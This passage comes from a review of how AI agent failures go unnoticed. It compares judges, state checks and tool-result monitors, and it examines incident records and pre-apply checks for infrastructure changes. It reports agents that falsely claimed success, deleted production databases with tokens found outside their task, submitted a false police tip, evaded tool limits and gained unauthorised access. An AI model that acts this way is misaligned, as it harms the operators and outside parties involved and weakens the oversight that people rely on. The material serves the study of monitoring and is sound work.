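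On AppWorld, a classifier that used the sequence of calls reached an AUROC of 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54. The test contained no successful runs, so these figures do not measure how well a monitor detects failure. A perfect judge would have rated every run a failure and scored 0.5. The classifier had learned only to predict whether a failing agent would admit that it had failed. The AppWorld results therefore confirm that false success is common, but not that classifiers detect failures better than judges.

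### Would an independent check help?

In the customer-service runs, false successes made up 45% of airline failures and 47% of retail failures, but only 3% of telecom failures. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the system. In telecom, the simulated customer can also check the system's state, so it can object if the agent claims a repair that hasn't worked. The agent then has a reason to try again or admit failure.

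This suggests, but doesn't prove, that independent checking helps. Only one domain was of this kind, it had 15 false successes, and its tasks differed from those in the other domains. Several of the phrases in Advani's search also concern refunds, reservations and orders, which suit airline and retail conversations better than telecom ones. A stronger test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the result.

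### Reading the state of the system

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared the sources of evidence more directly. One judge received the transcript and tool calls. Another, built on the same model, received neither but could inspect the files, databases and other state that the agent left behind. Across 127 harmful runs, the results were:

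| | State judge caught it | State judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Transcript judge caught it** | 66 | 10 |
| **Transcript judge missed it** | 33 | 18 |

The transcript judge caught 60% of the harms, the state judge caught 78%, and at least one of them caught 86%. False alarms rose along with detection. Of 86 harmless runs, the transcript judge flagged 6, the state judge flagged 14, and at least one of them flagged 15. Many of the harms were deliberate attacks, such as stealing files, so the detection rates may not carry over to unintentional mistakes.

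Two of the misses resemble the firewall example. In one, the agent had deleted a file, and without an earlier copy to compare, the state judge could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. The call record contained the delete command, but the judge had access only to the state. In the other, the harm had not yet happened when the judge checked. A judge that inspected the backup site in mid-March would have had the same problem.

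Comparing the state before and after a run reveals deleted items. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a judge that receives every difference between the two versions of a database and decides whether the intended change, and nothing else, was made. It made fewer labeling errors than a judge that scored the transcript. For the firewall, the comparison would list the deleted rule, but someone would still have to know that the rule mattered.

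*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that inspects the machine after the agent finishes. The verifier rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion. The table compares it with a judge that assesses a recording of the run in a single pass. A miss is a failed run accepted as successful, and a false alarm is a successful run rejected or left undecided.

| Test environment | Miss rate, recording judge | Miss rate, VeriCUA | False-alarm rate, recording judge | False-alarm rate, VeriCUA |
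|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 30.3% | 12.1% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 25.0% | 28.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

VeriCUA missed far fewer failures, but on two of the three benchmarks it still left more than a quarter of the successful runs unconfirmed.

Access to the environment's state helps less on some infrastructure-like tasks. In Shi, Wang and colleagues' *AJ-Bench* (2026), inspecting the environment raised two models' F1, a 100-point score that combines precision and recall, by about 13 points on average. On tasks with the Postgres database, it raised their scores by only about 2 and 6 points.

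A fixed program can be more reliable than either kind of judge if someone can specify the correct result in advance. On 120 tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), programs that read the application's state agreed with human reviewers on 113, while a language-model judge agreed on 95. But in the firewall example, nobody had written a check that the backup path must stay open.

### Checking tool results against learned rules

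A tool can also mislead the agent by returning wrong data in the expected format. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, check each result against "contracts", which are rules about what a normal result looks like. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with faulty tools, a program learns these rules from clean runs of other tasks. It accepts a rule only if every example obeys it and there are enough examples. For instance, it may learn that:

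- a price is always positive, after at least three examples
- the flight number in a result always matches the one in the request, after at least two
- a status is always one of a few known words, after at least four
- one number always follows from another by the same linear formula, after at least four

When a result breaks a contract, the monitor passes it on with a warning that names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could try. The agent may ignore the warning.

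The experiments altered the results the agent received but left the real data intact. On 80 ToolMaze tasks with such faults, four models together completed 35 of 320 runs without the monitor and 90 of 320 with it. In simulated retail service, the faults were an impossible order status or a payment that didn't match the items. One model completed 41 of 100 runs without the monitor and 55 with it. All of that gain came from runs with order-status faults, and its total on the payment faults didn't change.

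The list of other tools seems to have produced most of the ToolMaze gain. In a separate test, agents completed 29 of 114 runs with no warning, 30 when every result carried a warning but no list, and 43 when the warning came with the list. On another set of tasks, which had no faults, agents with the monitor failed five runs that they had completed without it and completed five that they had failed, so the total did not change.

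In an audit on ToolMaze, the detector flagged about 80% of faulty results and 1.4% of clean ones. Panthi and Abdelfattah then tested it on eight new kinds of fault, which were based on incidents Wu documented and whose author had not seen the types of contract. Detection fell to about 46%. In the run with the smaller of their two models, the detector caught 25 of 30 faults affecting structured values but 6 of 27 in plausible text. It caught one of nine substituted reference numbers.

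A contract cannot detect a fault that doesn't violate the property it checks. A wrong reference number passes if it has the right length and format. The zero on the firewall's hit counter would also pass, because it is a normal and accurate count.

### How many alarms are real?

The 616 false successes are 6.2% of the 9,876 customer-service runs. At that rate, 10,000 runs would include 620 false successes. A monitor that misses 20% of false successes and flags 10% of all other runs would flag 496 of those 620, along with 938 of the other 9,380 runs. Only 496 of its 1,434 alarms, or about 35%, would be correct.

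For nine alarms in ten to be right, the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.6%.

Mohammadi's step-by-step judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If the true rate were 3.6% and 5% of runs contained a mistake, nearly half of its alarms would be false.

A second monitor could help if the company acted only when both raised an alarm. If both monitors had the original error rates and their mistakes were independent, about 81% of their joint alarms would be correct, but they would miss 36% of false successes instead of 20%. If they always made the same mistakes, adding the second monitor would make no difference.

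### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Language models' errors seem far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

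When a model graded other models against its own answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel provides. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For k judges with average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same information is:

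k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, so even a unanimous panel can be mistaken.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges that compared pairs of answers, so together they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

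Coding shows a similar pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) uses AI agents to repeat a classic experiment in which programmers independently wrote the same program. The agents used 23 models, yet their failures were concentrated in a few recurring kinds of bug.

These studies give a company reason to doubt that a second model will catch the first one's mistake, though none of them measured how often a monitor approves an agent's wrong infrastructure changes.

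### Which monitors act before a tool call?

Most of these monitors were tested only on finished runs, so their results do not show that they could have prevented the harm.

| Monitor | Evidence it uses | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | User's messages and the agent's calls | Before a call |
| Outcome Monitors (Panthi and Abdelfattah) | Each call and its result | After a call, before the next one |
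| Judges and word-count classifiers (Advani) | Transcript or sequence of calls | After the run |
| Step-by-step judge (Mohammadi) | Transcript and every call | After the run |
| State judge (Setia and colleagues) | System state | After the run |
| VeriCUA (Sun and colleagues) | System state and any record of the run | After the run |

An outcome monitor can warn the agent before an irreversible call if an earlier result contained the wrong data. It cannot undo the call it has just checked and does not block the next one.

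Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested a second language model that reviewed each call before the harness ran it. Across two models and 80 tasks, agents completed 29 of 160 runs with no help, 35 with the reviewer and 53 with the outcome monitor. They adapted the reviewer from an earlier system and used different models from the original. The injected faults were in tool results, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well a reviewer would catch a mistaken deletion.

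A check after the run can still prevent harm if the irreversible action is part of another task, as the snapshot deletion is. But a judge that inspects the backup site only when the firewall agent finishes will find every expected copy there, so someone must schedule another inspection after the next transfer.

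## What do records of real incidents show?

Incident records describe failures that somebody running a real system eventually noticed, whereas experiments on monitors use failures that a researcher has planted or labelled. The records can therefore show how long such failures stay hidden, who finds them and which clues people overlooked. For AI agents, they consist of one detailed study of a single system and a growing number of public accounts of agents that deleted databases or acted on other people's websites. Research on large computer systems has documented the same problems without AI for longer.

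### Twenty-two incidents in one agent system

Wu gives a detailed account of incidents in the personal assistant he runs. The assistant answers his messages, keeps a collection of notes and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which use a language model to write summaries and send them to him. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, he collected all 22 incidents that reached the live system, continued for a time while all automated indicators stayed green, and ended with a full written analysis. He sorted them by the mechanism that hid the error, because the same mechanisms kept appearing in unrelated jobs.

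| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system or another platform behaves unexpectedly | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool stopped at an invalid character and took the monitoring script down with it for seven days |
| The code relies on a wrong assumption | 4 | A function looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong, and worked without its filter for five days |
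| Programs drop or shorten the error message | 5 | The nightly summary failed, and the alert did not mention the exhausted quota |
| A language model turns an error into a believable story | 4 | Error messages became a report on an invented industry crisis |
| Someone skips a step, or a diagnostic tool is blocked | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Only the fourth mechanism is specific to language models. In the example, a malformed character in scraped text caused a request to fail, and a logging function wrote the error message to the channel that the next program read as data. A model asked to find themes in Wu's notes therefore received lines of error text. It wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent this to Wu as a routine digest. Wu calls such a failure "fail-plausible".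 The most important fix was a small code change that sent error messages to a separate channel.

Most of the incidents that he describes at length began in the software around the model. One began with the agent's own tool call, and it resembles the deletion of the firewall rule. After finishing a task, the agent wrote a note in a file named HEARTBEAT.md saying that the task was done. Whenever that file contained text, the surrounding software instructed the model to answer with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention, and another program removed the code word from outgoing messages. For 13 hours, every message Wu sent got an empty reply.

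The agent's call had succeeded, and each program worked as designed. A gate could have detected the danger only by interpreting the filename, just as a gate for the firewall would have to account for the purpose of the transfer rule.

### Sixty-seven checks that ran no code

Wu's system audits its own configuration every day using short code checks stored in a settings file. The audit program read this code from one field, but 67 checks had theirs in a field with a different name. Wu writes that for months the program ran an empty string for each of those checks, which produces no error, and recorded a pass. The audit had 827 checks by the end of the study, so the empty ones would have made up about 8% of it.

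He found the 67 checks, none of which could detect anything, because he had started testing each new check by deliberately breaking what it was meant to protect. One new check still passed, and he traced the reason. This method is a proof test applied to the diagnostics. An engineer who calculated diagnostic coverage from the list of checks would have counted all 67.

The same audit had an earlier fault of this kind. Its summary counted checks that returned "fail" but ignored those that crashed, so it reported that all its rules held while an unknown number of checks weren't working.

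### How long the failures lasted, and who found them

Wu reports silent periods of 13 hours to 60 days, the longest for the failed backup to an external disk. The range is approximate, because he also describes a nine-hour outage and the empty checks that lasted for months.

In one nine-hour outage, the program that carried all messages stopped, and three alarms failed to reach the operator. A filter for quiet hours held back alerts on both channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A second program detected the problem but only wrote a warning to a log. A restart script then reported success without checking whether the service was working.

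The failures that went unnoticed longest came from things that no test covered, such as file permissions on the live computer, a missing line in a schedule, or a monitor that nobody was checking. Complicated code did not cause them. Each part was simple and worked when tested alone.

A person reading the system's output found about 70% of the failures. Wu would notice, for example, that a digest seemed shallow or had not arrived. He now spends half an hour a week using the assistant as an ordinary user would, without changing any code. The system's 4,286 automated tests found almost none of the failures, partly because any failure they did find never became a silent incident.

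Reading the output can catch failures in an assistant that writes to its owner every day. It would help much less with the broken backup path, which changes nothing that anyone reads. The 70% figure is also a rough estimate from one unusually attentive owner.

### What the existing checks could have prevented

Partway through the study, Wu checked whether the audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could have caught that incident. It could not have fully caught any of them, but it would have given partial warning of two. For 13 of the 15, he judged that the checks he had added since would prevent the same kind of incident at least half of the time or in half of the respects that mattered.

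The audit fully caught none of the collected incidents, but this is less surprising given that it ran daily. An incident it could fully catch would probably have triggered an alarm and never entered the collection. In 12 of the 15 cases, the audit had no relevant check because nobody had thought of that kind of problem, so running the existing checks more often would not have helped in those cases.

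The figure of 13 out of 15 is Wu's judgement of his own repairs, and it concerns repeats of known incidents. Some repairs failed quickly. He once fixed a script that was missing a line needed to load other code. Two days later, an automated editing tool introduced the same mistake into eight scripts. In each one, error-handling code caught the resulting error and skipped the new validation step so that work could continue. After Wu wrote programs to scan all the code automatically for such mistakes, he recorded no further repeats of them.

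He also divides the cause of each incident into three parts: a trigger that starts it, an amplifier that spreads it and a concealer that hides it. In the firewall example, the trigger is the agent's deletion of the transfer rule. The amplifier is a cleanup task that runs as if every snapshot had a copy, and the concealer is a backup job that reports success as soon as a snapshot is in the queue. Teaching the agent to read hit counters more carefully would remove one trigger, but an engineer could still delete the rule by hand. Changing the cleanup task would protect the snapshot in both cases.

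The study has serious limits as a source of general figures. It covers one system on one computer over eight weeks. Wu and an AI model, Claude, classified the incidents together, and no independent reviewer repeated the work. Claude also helped write the incident analyses and the paper. Two or three of the incidents might reasonably not count as silent failures, and the study does not include failures that were still undetected in June.

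### Hidden errors in large computer systems

Much larger organisations have similar problems. At Microsoft, users noticed gray failures that monitoring programs did not detect. Huang and colleagues analysed selected cases, so their paper does not show how common gray failures are. Hardware can also slow down without stopping. Wu writes that Gunawi and colleagues first collected 101 reports of such faults, some of which took hundreds of hours to diagnose.

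A closer match to the deleted firewall rule is a latent configuration error, a wrong setting that does no harm until the program uses it. In *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (2016), Tianyin Xu and colleagues examined settings that control how widely used server programs handle faults. A program may not use such a setting when it starts, so a wrong value can go unnoticed until a fault occurs. Depending on the program, between 14% and 93% of the settings related to reliability, availability and maintenance had no code to check them at startup.

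Software can also violate a guarantee to its users without crashing or reporting an error. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Chang Lou and colleagues, 2022) examines 109 such failures in nine widely used distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers. For example, a system may keep a temporary record after the client that created it disconnects, even though the system guarantees that the record will be removed. Most of the failures violated guarantees that had been in place since the software's first stable release, so years of use and testing had not been enough to prevent them.

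Checks on configuration can fail too. Amazon's account of its outage in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025 describes a check whose result went out of date. Programs called enactors regularly apply plans that list the network addresses of DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. Before applying a plan, an enactor checks that the plan is newer than the one in use.

One enactor made this check and then ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, a second enactor applied a much newer plan. The slow enactor then finished and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Next, the second enactor ran a routine cleanup of very old plans and deleted the one now in use, which removed every address for the service in that region.

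Customers noticed this failure at once, unlike the firewall failure. But both cleanups destroyed something important because they relied on an assumption that was no longer true. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, the service that directs web traffic to many Microsoft products and customers. Microsoft's first account blamed a software defect that had let the change bypass the checks meant to block it.

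### The PocketOS deletion

Press reports of the PocketOS deletion disagree about what the agent was doing and what access it had. The best evidence comes from the company's founder and from Railway, its hosting provider, although each had a reason to emphasise the other's mistakes.

Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that on 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage the company's web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the production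 database.

Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that PocketOS was instead using the agent on live infrastructure, not in a test environment. The two accounts are compatible if one refers to the agent's task, which concerned staging, and the other to its access, since the token let it reach production.

Crane also writes that Railway, the hosting company, offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies for the company that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process for creating one did not make the choice clear. The token in this incident had the widest access possible and could reach everything in the account.

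When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because it wrote the explanation after learning the outcome. But the explanation does identify a useful check that the agent or a gate could have made before the deletion, which was to look up which environment used the volume.

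The backups, by contrast, appeared to be lost but still existed. Crane believed that they had disappeared with the volume, and he restored the service from a three-month-old copy. Railway kept separate copies at another site, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, two days after the deletion. According to Railway's chief executive, the work took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact.

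For those two days, Crane could see that the database was gone, but he could not tell from anything he observed that it was recoverable. Meanwhile, his customers rebuilt their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

### A production database used as scratch space

On 28 July 2026, a Claude Opus 5 agent erased the live database of a developer's personal website, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The developer had given the agent direct access to the database and asked it to repair the structure. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a widely used database tool, that compares two versions of a database's structure.

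The "migrate diff" command calculates differences by rebuilding one version in a disposable "shadow" database, although its name suggests that it only reports them. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains on Prisma's website that the command wipes this shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The agent had given the production database's address as the shadow address, so Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

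Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, adds that the tool began rebuilding the structure from an outdated folder. Two tables vanished completely because they were missing from that folder. Within minutes, the agent stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

The problem was visible in the command itself, because the shadow address belonged to a live database. A program could have checked that address against a list of production addresses before running the command. A gate that judged the command by its name could easily have mistaken it for a harmless comparison.

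People make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi describes running the same command with the same error and does not mention an agent. The database had been healthy, with 66 structural changes applied, and ended up with no tables. Counting the July case only as an AI failure would therefore miss part of the cause, though an agent that runs many commands has more chances to make the mistake.

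An earlier case also involved confusion about which resources were live. Engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent destroyed the network, services and database of a live course platform. Fortune (2026) traces this to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to treat the real system as safe to delete. Grigorev noticed nothing wrong until the destruction had begun. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

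### A false police tip found ten weeks later

People soon notice a deleted database because they are using it, but a message to a stranger may go unnoticed. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in and submitted the tip form.

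Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude submitted a form claiming to remember someone matching a suspect's description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited steps such as logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms, so a gate that enforced them exactly would have allowed the submission.

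Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police about it on 7 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The police then found the tip in their records, where it had been marked as spam and had gone no further.

Each organisation had part of the evidence from the start. The police had the tip, but the sender had left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic had a transcript of the model filling in the form, but nobody there had identified the problem. An alert on every form submitted to an outside site might have revealed the problem on the first day, though a test that involves random web pages could produce many such alerts.

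The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic sorts them into four groups: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. It considers their real-world impact minimal.

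Two of the form cases show how an agent can take an irreversible step without noticing. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. In a different test, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice version failed to load or the model closed it by accident.

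Anthropic had already been late to find a more serious incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models were taking part in security tests and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and the company noticed the omission in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. The missing set contained the fourth case, from January.

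### Which cases were silent, and when?

In the table, "before" means before the action or fault took effect. The last column lists a fact that existed or was easy to obtain, but that nobody used in time.

| Case | Silent before? | Silent after? | Signal that nobody used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring script stops (Wu) | Yes | Yes, for 7 days | The time of the script's last run |
| Filter stops working (Wu) | Yes | Yes, for 5 days | A line in the log |
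| Summary fails for lack of quota (Wu) | Yes | Partly: the alert gave no cause | The provider's full response |
| Invented industry crisis (Wu) | No, there was an error | Yes, to automated checks | The original error message |
| Daily job never runs (Wu) | Yes | Yes | The job's absence from the schedule |
| Agent writes to a reserved file (Wu) | Yes | To automated checks, for 13 hours | The meaning of the filename |
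| Backup to external disk fails (Wu) | Yes | Yes, for 60 days | The operating system's log |
| Sixty-seven empty checks (Wu) | Yes | Yes, for months | Whether each check could fail |
| Gray failures at Microsoft | Varies | To the monitor, but not to users | What users experienced |
| Latent configuration errors | Yes | Until the setting is needed | A test of the setting |
| Silent semantic violations | Yes | Until someone notices wrong behaviour | A comparison with what the software promises |
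| DynamoDB outage | Yes, the check had passed | No | A fresh check just before the change |
| Azure Front Door outage | Yes | No | Whether the safety checks had worked |
| PocketOS deletion (Crane) | Yes | No | Which environment used the volume |
| Shadow database (AI Incident Database) | Yes | No | The production address in the command |
| Course platform (Fortune) | Yes | Only briefly | Which resources were live |
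| False police tip (Search Engine Journal) | Yes | Yes, for 72 days | The transcript and the police record |
| Intrusion in January (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes, for about seven months | The transcript |

Almost none of the cases gave a detectable signal beforehand. How soon someone noticed depended mainly on whether anybody was using the thing that broke. The three deleted databases had users or a developer working on them, while the empty checks, the backup disk and the police tip did not affect anyone's daily work.

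The last column may give too hopeful a picture. In every row, some fact could have revealed the problem, but that fact is usually also what let someone discover and report the case. A failure that no available observation distinguishes from a success is unlikely to appear in any record. The decisive fact is also easier to pick out afterwards. Before the PocketOS deletion, the environment of one volume was among thousands of details a monitor could have looked up.

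### Why these records cannot give failure rates

To calculate a failure rate, one needs the number of failures and the number of opportunities to fail. Public records provide neither. The number of cases that reach them depends on four quantities:

recorded cases = N × p × d × r

An incident database shows only the product N × p × d × r, where N is the number of actions that agents take, p is the probability that an action causes a failure, d is the share of failures that someone notices, and r is the share of noticed failures that someone reports publicly.

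Very different failure rates can produce the same public record. Suppose agents take a million actions and ten failures become public. There may have been 1,000 failures, of which people noticed 10% and reported 10% of those. Or there may have been 20, of which people noticed about 70% and reported about 70% of those. The failure rate would be fifty times higher in the first case.

Incident records also understate the share of failures that are silent. If agents cause 100 obvious failures and 100 silent ones, and people notice 90 of the obvious ones but only five of the silent ones, silent failures will make up half of all failures but only about 5% of recorded ones. The many public accounts of deleted databases therefore don't show that deletion is the most common serious mistake, since it may only be the easiest to notice.

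Failures that stay silent for a long time are especially likely to be missing from Wu's collection, because it covers only 54 days. If failures started evenly over those 54 days and each went undetected for 13 hours, almost all would be discovered before the period ended. If each went undetected for 30 days, only the 44% that started in the first 24 days would be. A failure that goes undetected for 60 days can appear only if it started before the period began, as the backup failure must have. The true average silence is therefore probably longer than the recorded one.

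Even when every transcript is kept, someone still has to search them. After finding the January intrusion, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that the search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Four incidents in 481 million runs is not a reliable estimate of how often such incidents happen, because many of those runs gave the model no chance to reach an outside system and all four incidents came from tests built by the same partner. Finding the four again also shows only that the search recognises incidents like them. If Claude tends to overlook some kind of incident, using it to review more transcripts will not reveal that kind. The company published these results on 9 September and discovered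 the police tip almost three weeks later, though the tip was much less severe than the incidents the search was looking for. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, an expert whom Reuters interviewed suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed.

Even records of known incidents can contain uncorrected errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, lists the loss of all backups and significant data, although Railway recovered the data. Anyone who relied on such entries to estimate the damage from agent failures would overstate the damage in this case. Wu recommends that every incident report state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it, but few public accounts of agent incidents give both.

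A company could estimate how often its agents make harmful changes by fully investigating a random sample of their changes, including those that seemed fine. If it examined 300 changes and found none harmful, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all changes were harmful. As in testing, this works only if the investigators recognise harmful changes. They might not recognise the deleted firewall rule as harmful until the next transfer failed.

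## Which configuration errors can be stopped before a change is applied?

Investigating a change afterwards cannot bring back a deleted snapshot, so companies also check changes before applying them. Infrastructure changes are easier to check in advance than most of an agent's work, because standard tools can compute what a change would do without applying it. Some checks use only the text of one file, while others also use further information, up to what a colleague remembers, and each added source exposes a different kind of error.

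### From a file to the live system

Many companies describe their servers, networks and firewall rules in text files, a practice called infrastructure as code. The files give the desired result, such as three servers behind a firewall, and a program works out the steps. Terraform is the most widely used such program. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, distinguish three versions of the same infrastructure: the files that engineers write, a state file in which Terraform records the resources it manages, and the live system. No central record covers the live system, so a program has to query the cloud provider about one resource at a time.

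An engineer or agent first edits the configuration file. Terraform's "plan" command then does a dry run. It compares the file with the recorded state and lists everything the change would create, update or destroy, without applying the change (*Terraform*, 2022). After a person or program approves the list, the "apply" command carries it out.

A check that runs before changes are applied works better when it can see the complete list of changes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that a checker with the full plan can reject it before anything irreversible happens, while a checker that receives one action at a time can't examine actions the agent hasn't generated yet. An agent that types commands directly into a firewall loses this advantage.

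The live system can also drift from the file. Engineers at a major cloud provider told Yang and colleagues that they often change live systems directly to fix an outage, tune performance or find a bug, and that the file may never be updated to match. Drift can even begin when Terraform creates a resource. According to *RIVA* (2026), some resources start with missing or wrong settings and no error message.

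Terraform detects changes to resources it manages and reverses them at the next update, even if somebody made them for a good reason. It does not detect resources that people created without it, so the dry run leaves them out.

If an engineer had added the transfer rule by hand during an outage, and Terraform managed the firewall's whole rule list, an agent making an unrelated change could delete the rule by applying a file that lacked it. The dry run would list the deletion, but perhaps among dozens of other changes. If instead the rule was in the file and the agent deleted it directly from the firewall, the next routine update would correct this drift by restoring the rule, in time to save both snapshots if the update ran before 10 May.

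Companies can scan for drift, but the scans produce many alerts. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) sorts these alerts into four severity levels by resource type and the setting that changed. Across more than 150 Terraform workspaces, filtering by severity removed 73% of the alerts and kept 94% of the changes that mattered for security.

### Syntax and schema checks

The simplest checks read only the configuration file. A syntax check tests whether a program can parse it. Schema validation compares the file with the provider's list of resource types and the settings each one accepts, which catches misspelt or invented settings. Neither check detects a valid setting that is wrong for its purpose.

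In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) had three language models repair 50 Terraform files, each with a known security fault. Every repair had valid syntax, but when the models had one attempt, 32% to 50% of their repairs removed the fault without adding a new one.

One file left a server's disk unencrypted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded by changing a different setting so that the server would no longer get a public internet address. The disk would have stayed unencrypted, and anything that reached the server through its public address would have lost its connection. A reviewer could easily take this change for a security improvement.

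Schema errors are more common when a model writes a file from scratch. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) gave models 186 requests for Amazon cloud infrastructure and recorded the first check that each answer failed. Of GPT-5.4's first attempts, 28 failed validation, 14 failed the dry run, 28 passed both but broke a written rule, and 116 passed every check. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a much smaller model, failed validation on 144 of the requests.

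### Rules over the dry run

Engineers can write a company's rules as a program that examines the dry run, an approach called policy as code. A rule might reject any plan that destroys a database or opens a server to the whole internet. Because the dry run lists consequences, such a rule can catch dangers that are hard to spot in the edited text. For example, renaming a database in a Terraform file can make Terraform destroy it and create an empty one. Such rules also belong to the class that Ray proved a gate can enforce.

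Policy as code misses errors that nobody has written a rule for, and the rules can be wrong. In one of Jouini's experiments, GPT-4o could look up documentation and retry up to three times after an error. It passed 157 of the 186 tasks, and in 14 of its 29 failures, the only problem was that it broke a written rule. Jouini then repeated the experiment with the text of the rules in the prompt, and GPT-4o passed 11 of those 14 tasks.

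The rules for those 11 tasks required particular labels, such as calling a storage bucket "example", that were not in the requests. For the other three tasks, two sets of rules contradicted themselves and one check looked in the wrong part of the data. By Jouini's account, none of the 14 rejections exposed a real fault in the infrastructure, and a company would have counted them all as false alarms. A company's own rules may be better than a benchmark's, but engineers still need to test them on changes they know to be good or bad.

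A company could also use policy as code to enforce the earlier idea of requiring a year of traffic records. This check would have blocked the deletion of the transfer rule without needing any information about backups.

### A firewall policy that is both on and off

In Ruddell's infrastructure example of silent commitment failure, an agent with authority over a company's systems both enables and disables the same firewall policy. If the model shows no sign of conflict, he writes, "no runtime monitoring system would detect the error before the command executes."

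His experiments do not support a claim that broad, because he looked for signals inside models and did not test programs that examine the proposed change. The contradiction is in the change itself, whatever the model's activations look like. If one block of a Terraform file sets the same option to both "on" and "off", Terraform rejects the file because each option can have only one value.

A contradiction can also be less obvious. Suppose an agent proposes these two rules for a firewall that applies the first rule a packet matches:

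| Rule | Action | From | To | Port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny | 10.1.0.0 to 10.1.0.255 (main site) | 10.2.0.8 (backup server) | Any |
| 2 | Allow | 10.1.0.5 (database server) | 10.2.0.8 (backup server) | 22 |

A short program can compare the rules one column at a time. The database server's address lies inside the main site's range, both rules have the same destination, and "any" includes port 22. Every packet that matches rule 2 therefore matches rule 1 first, so rule 2 never takes effect and the firewall blocks the backups.

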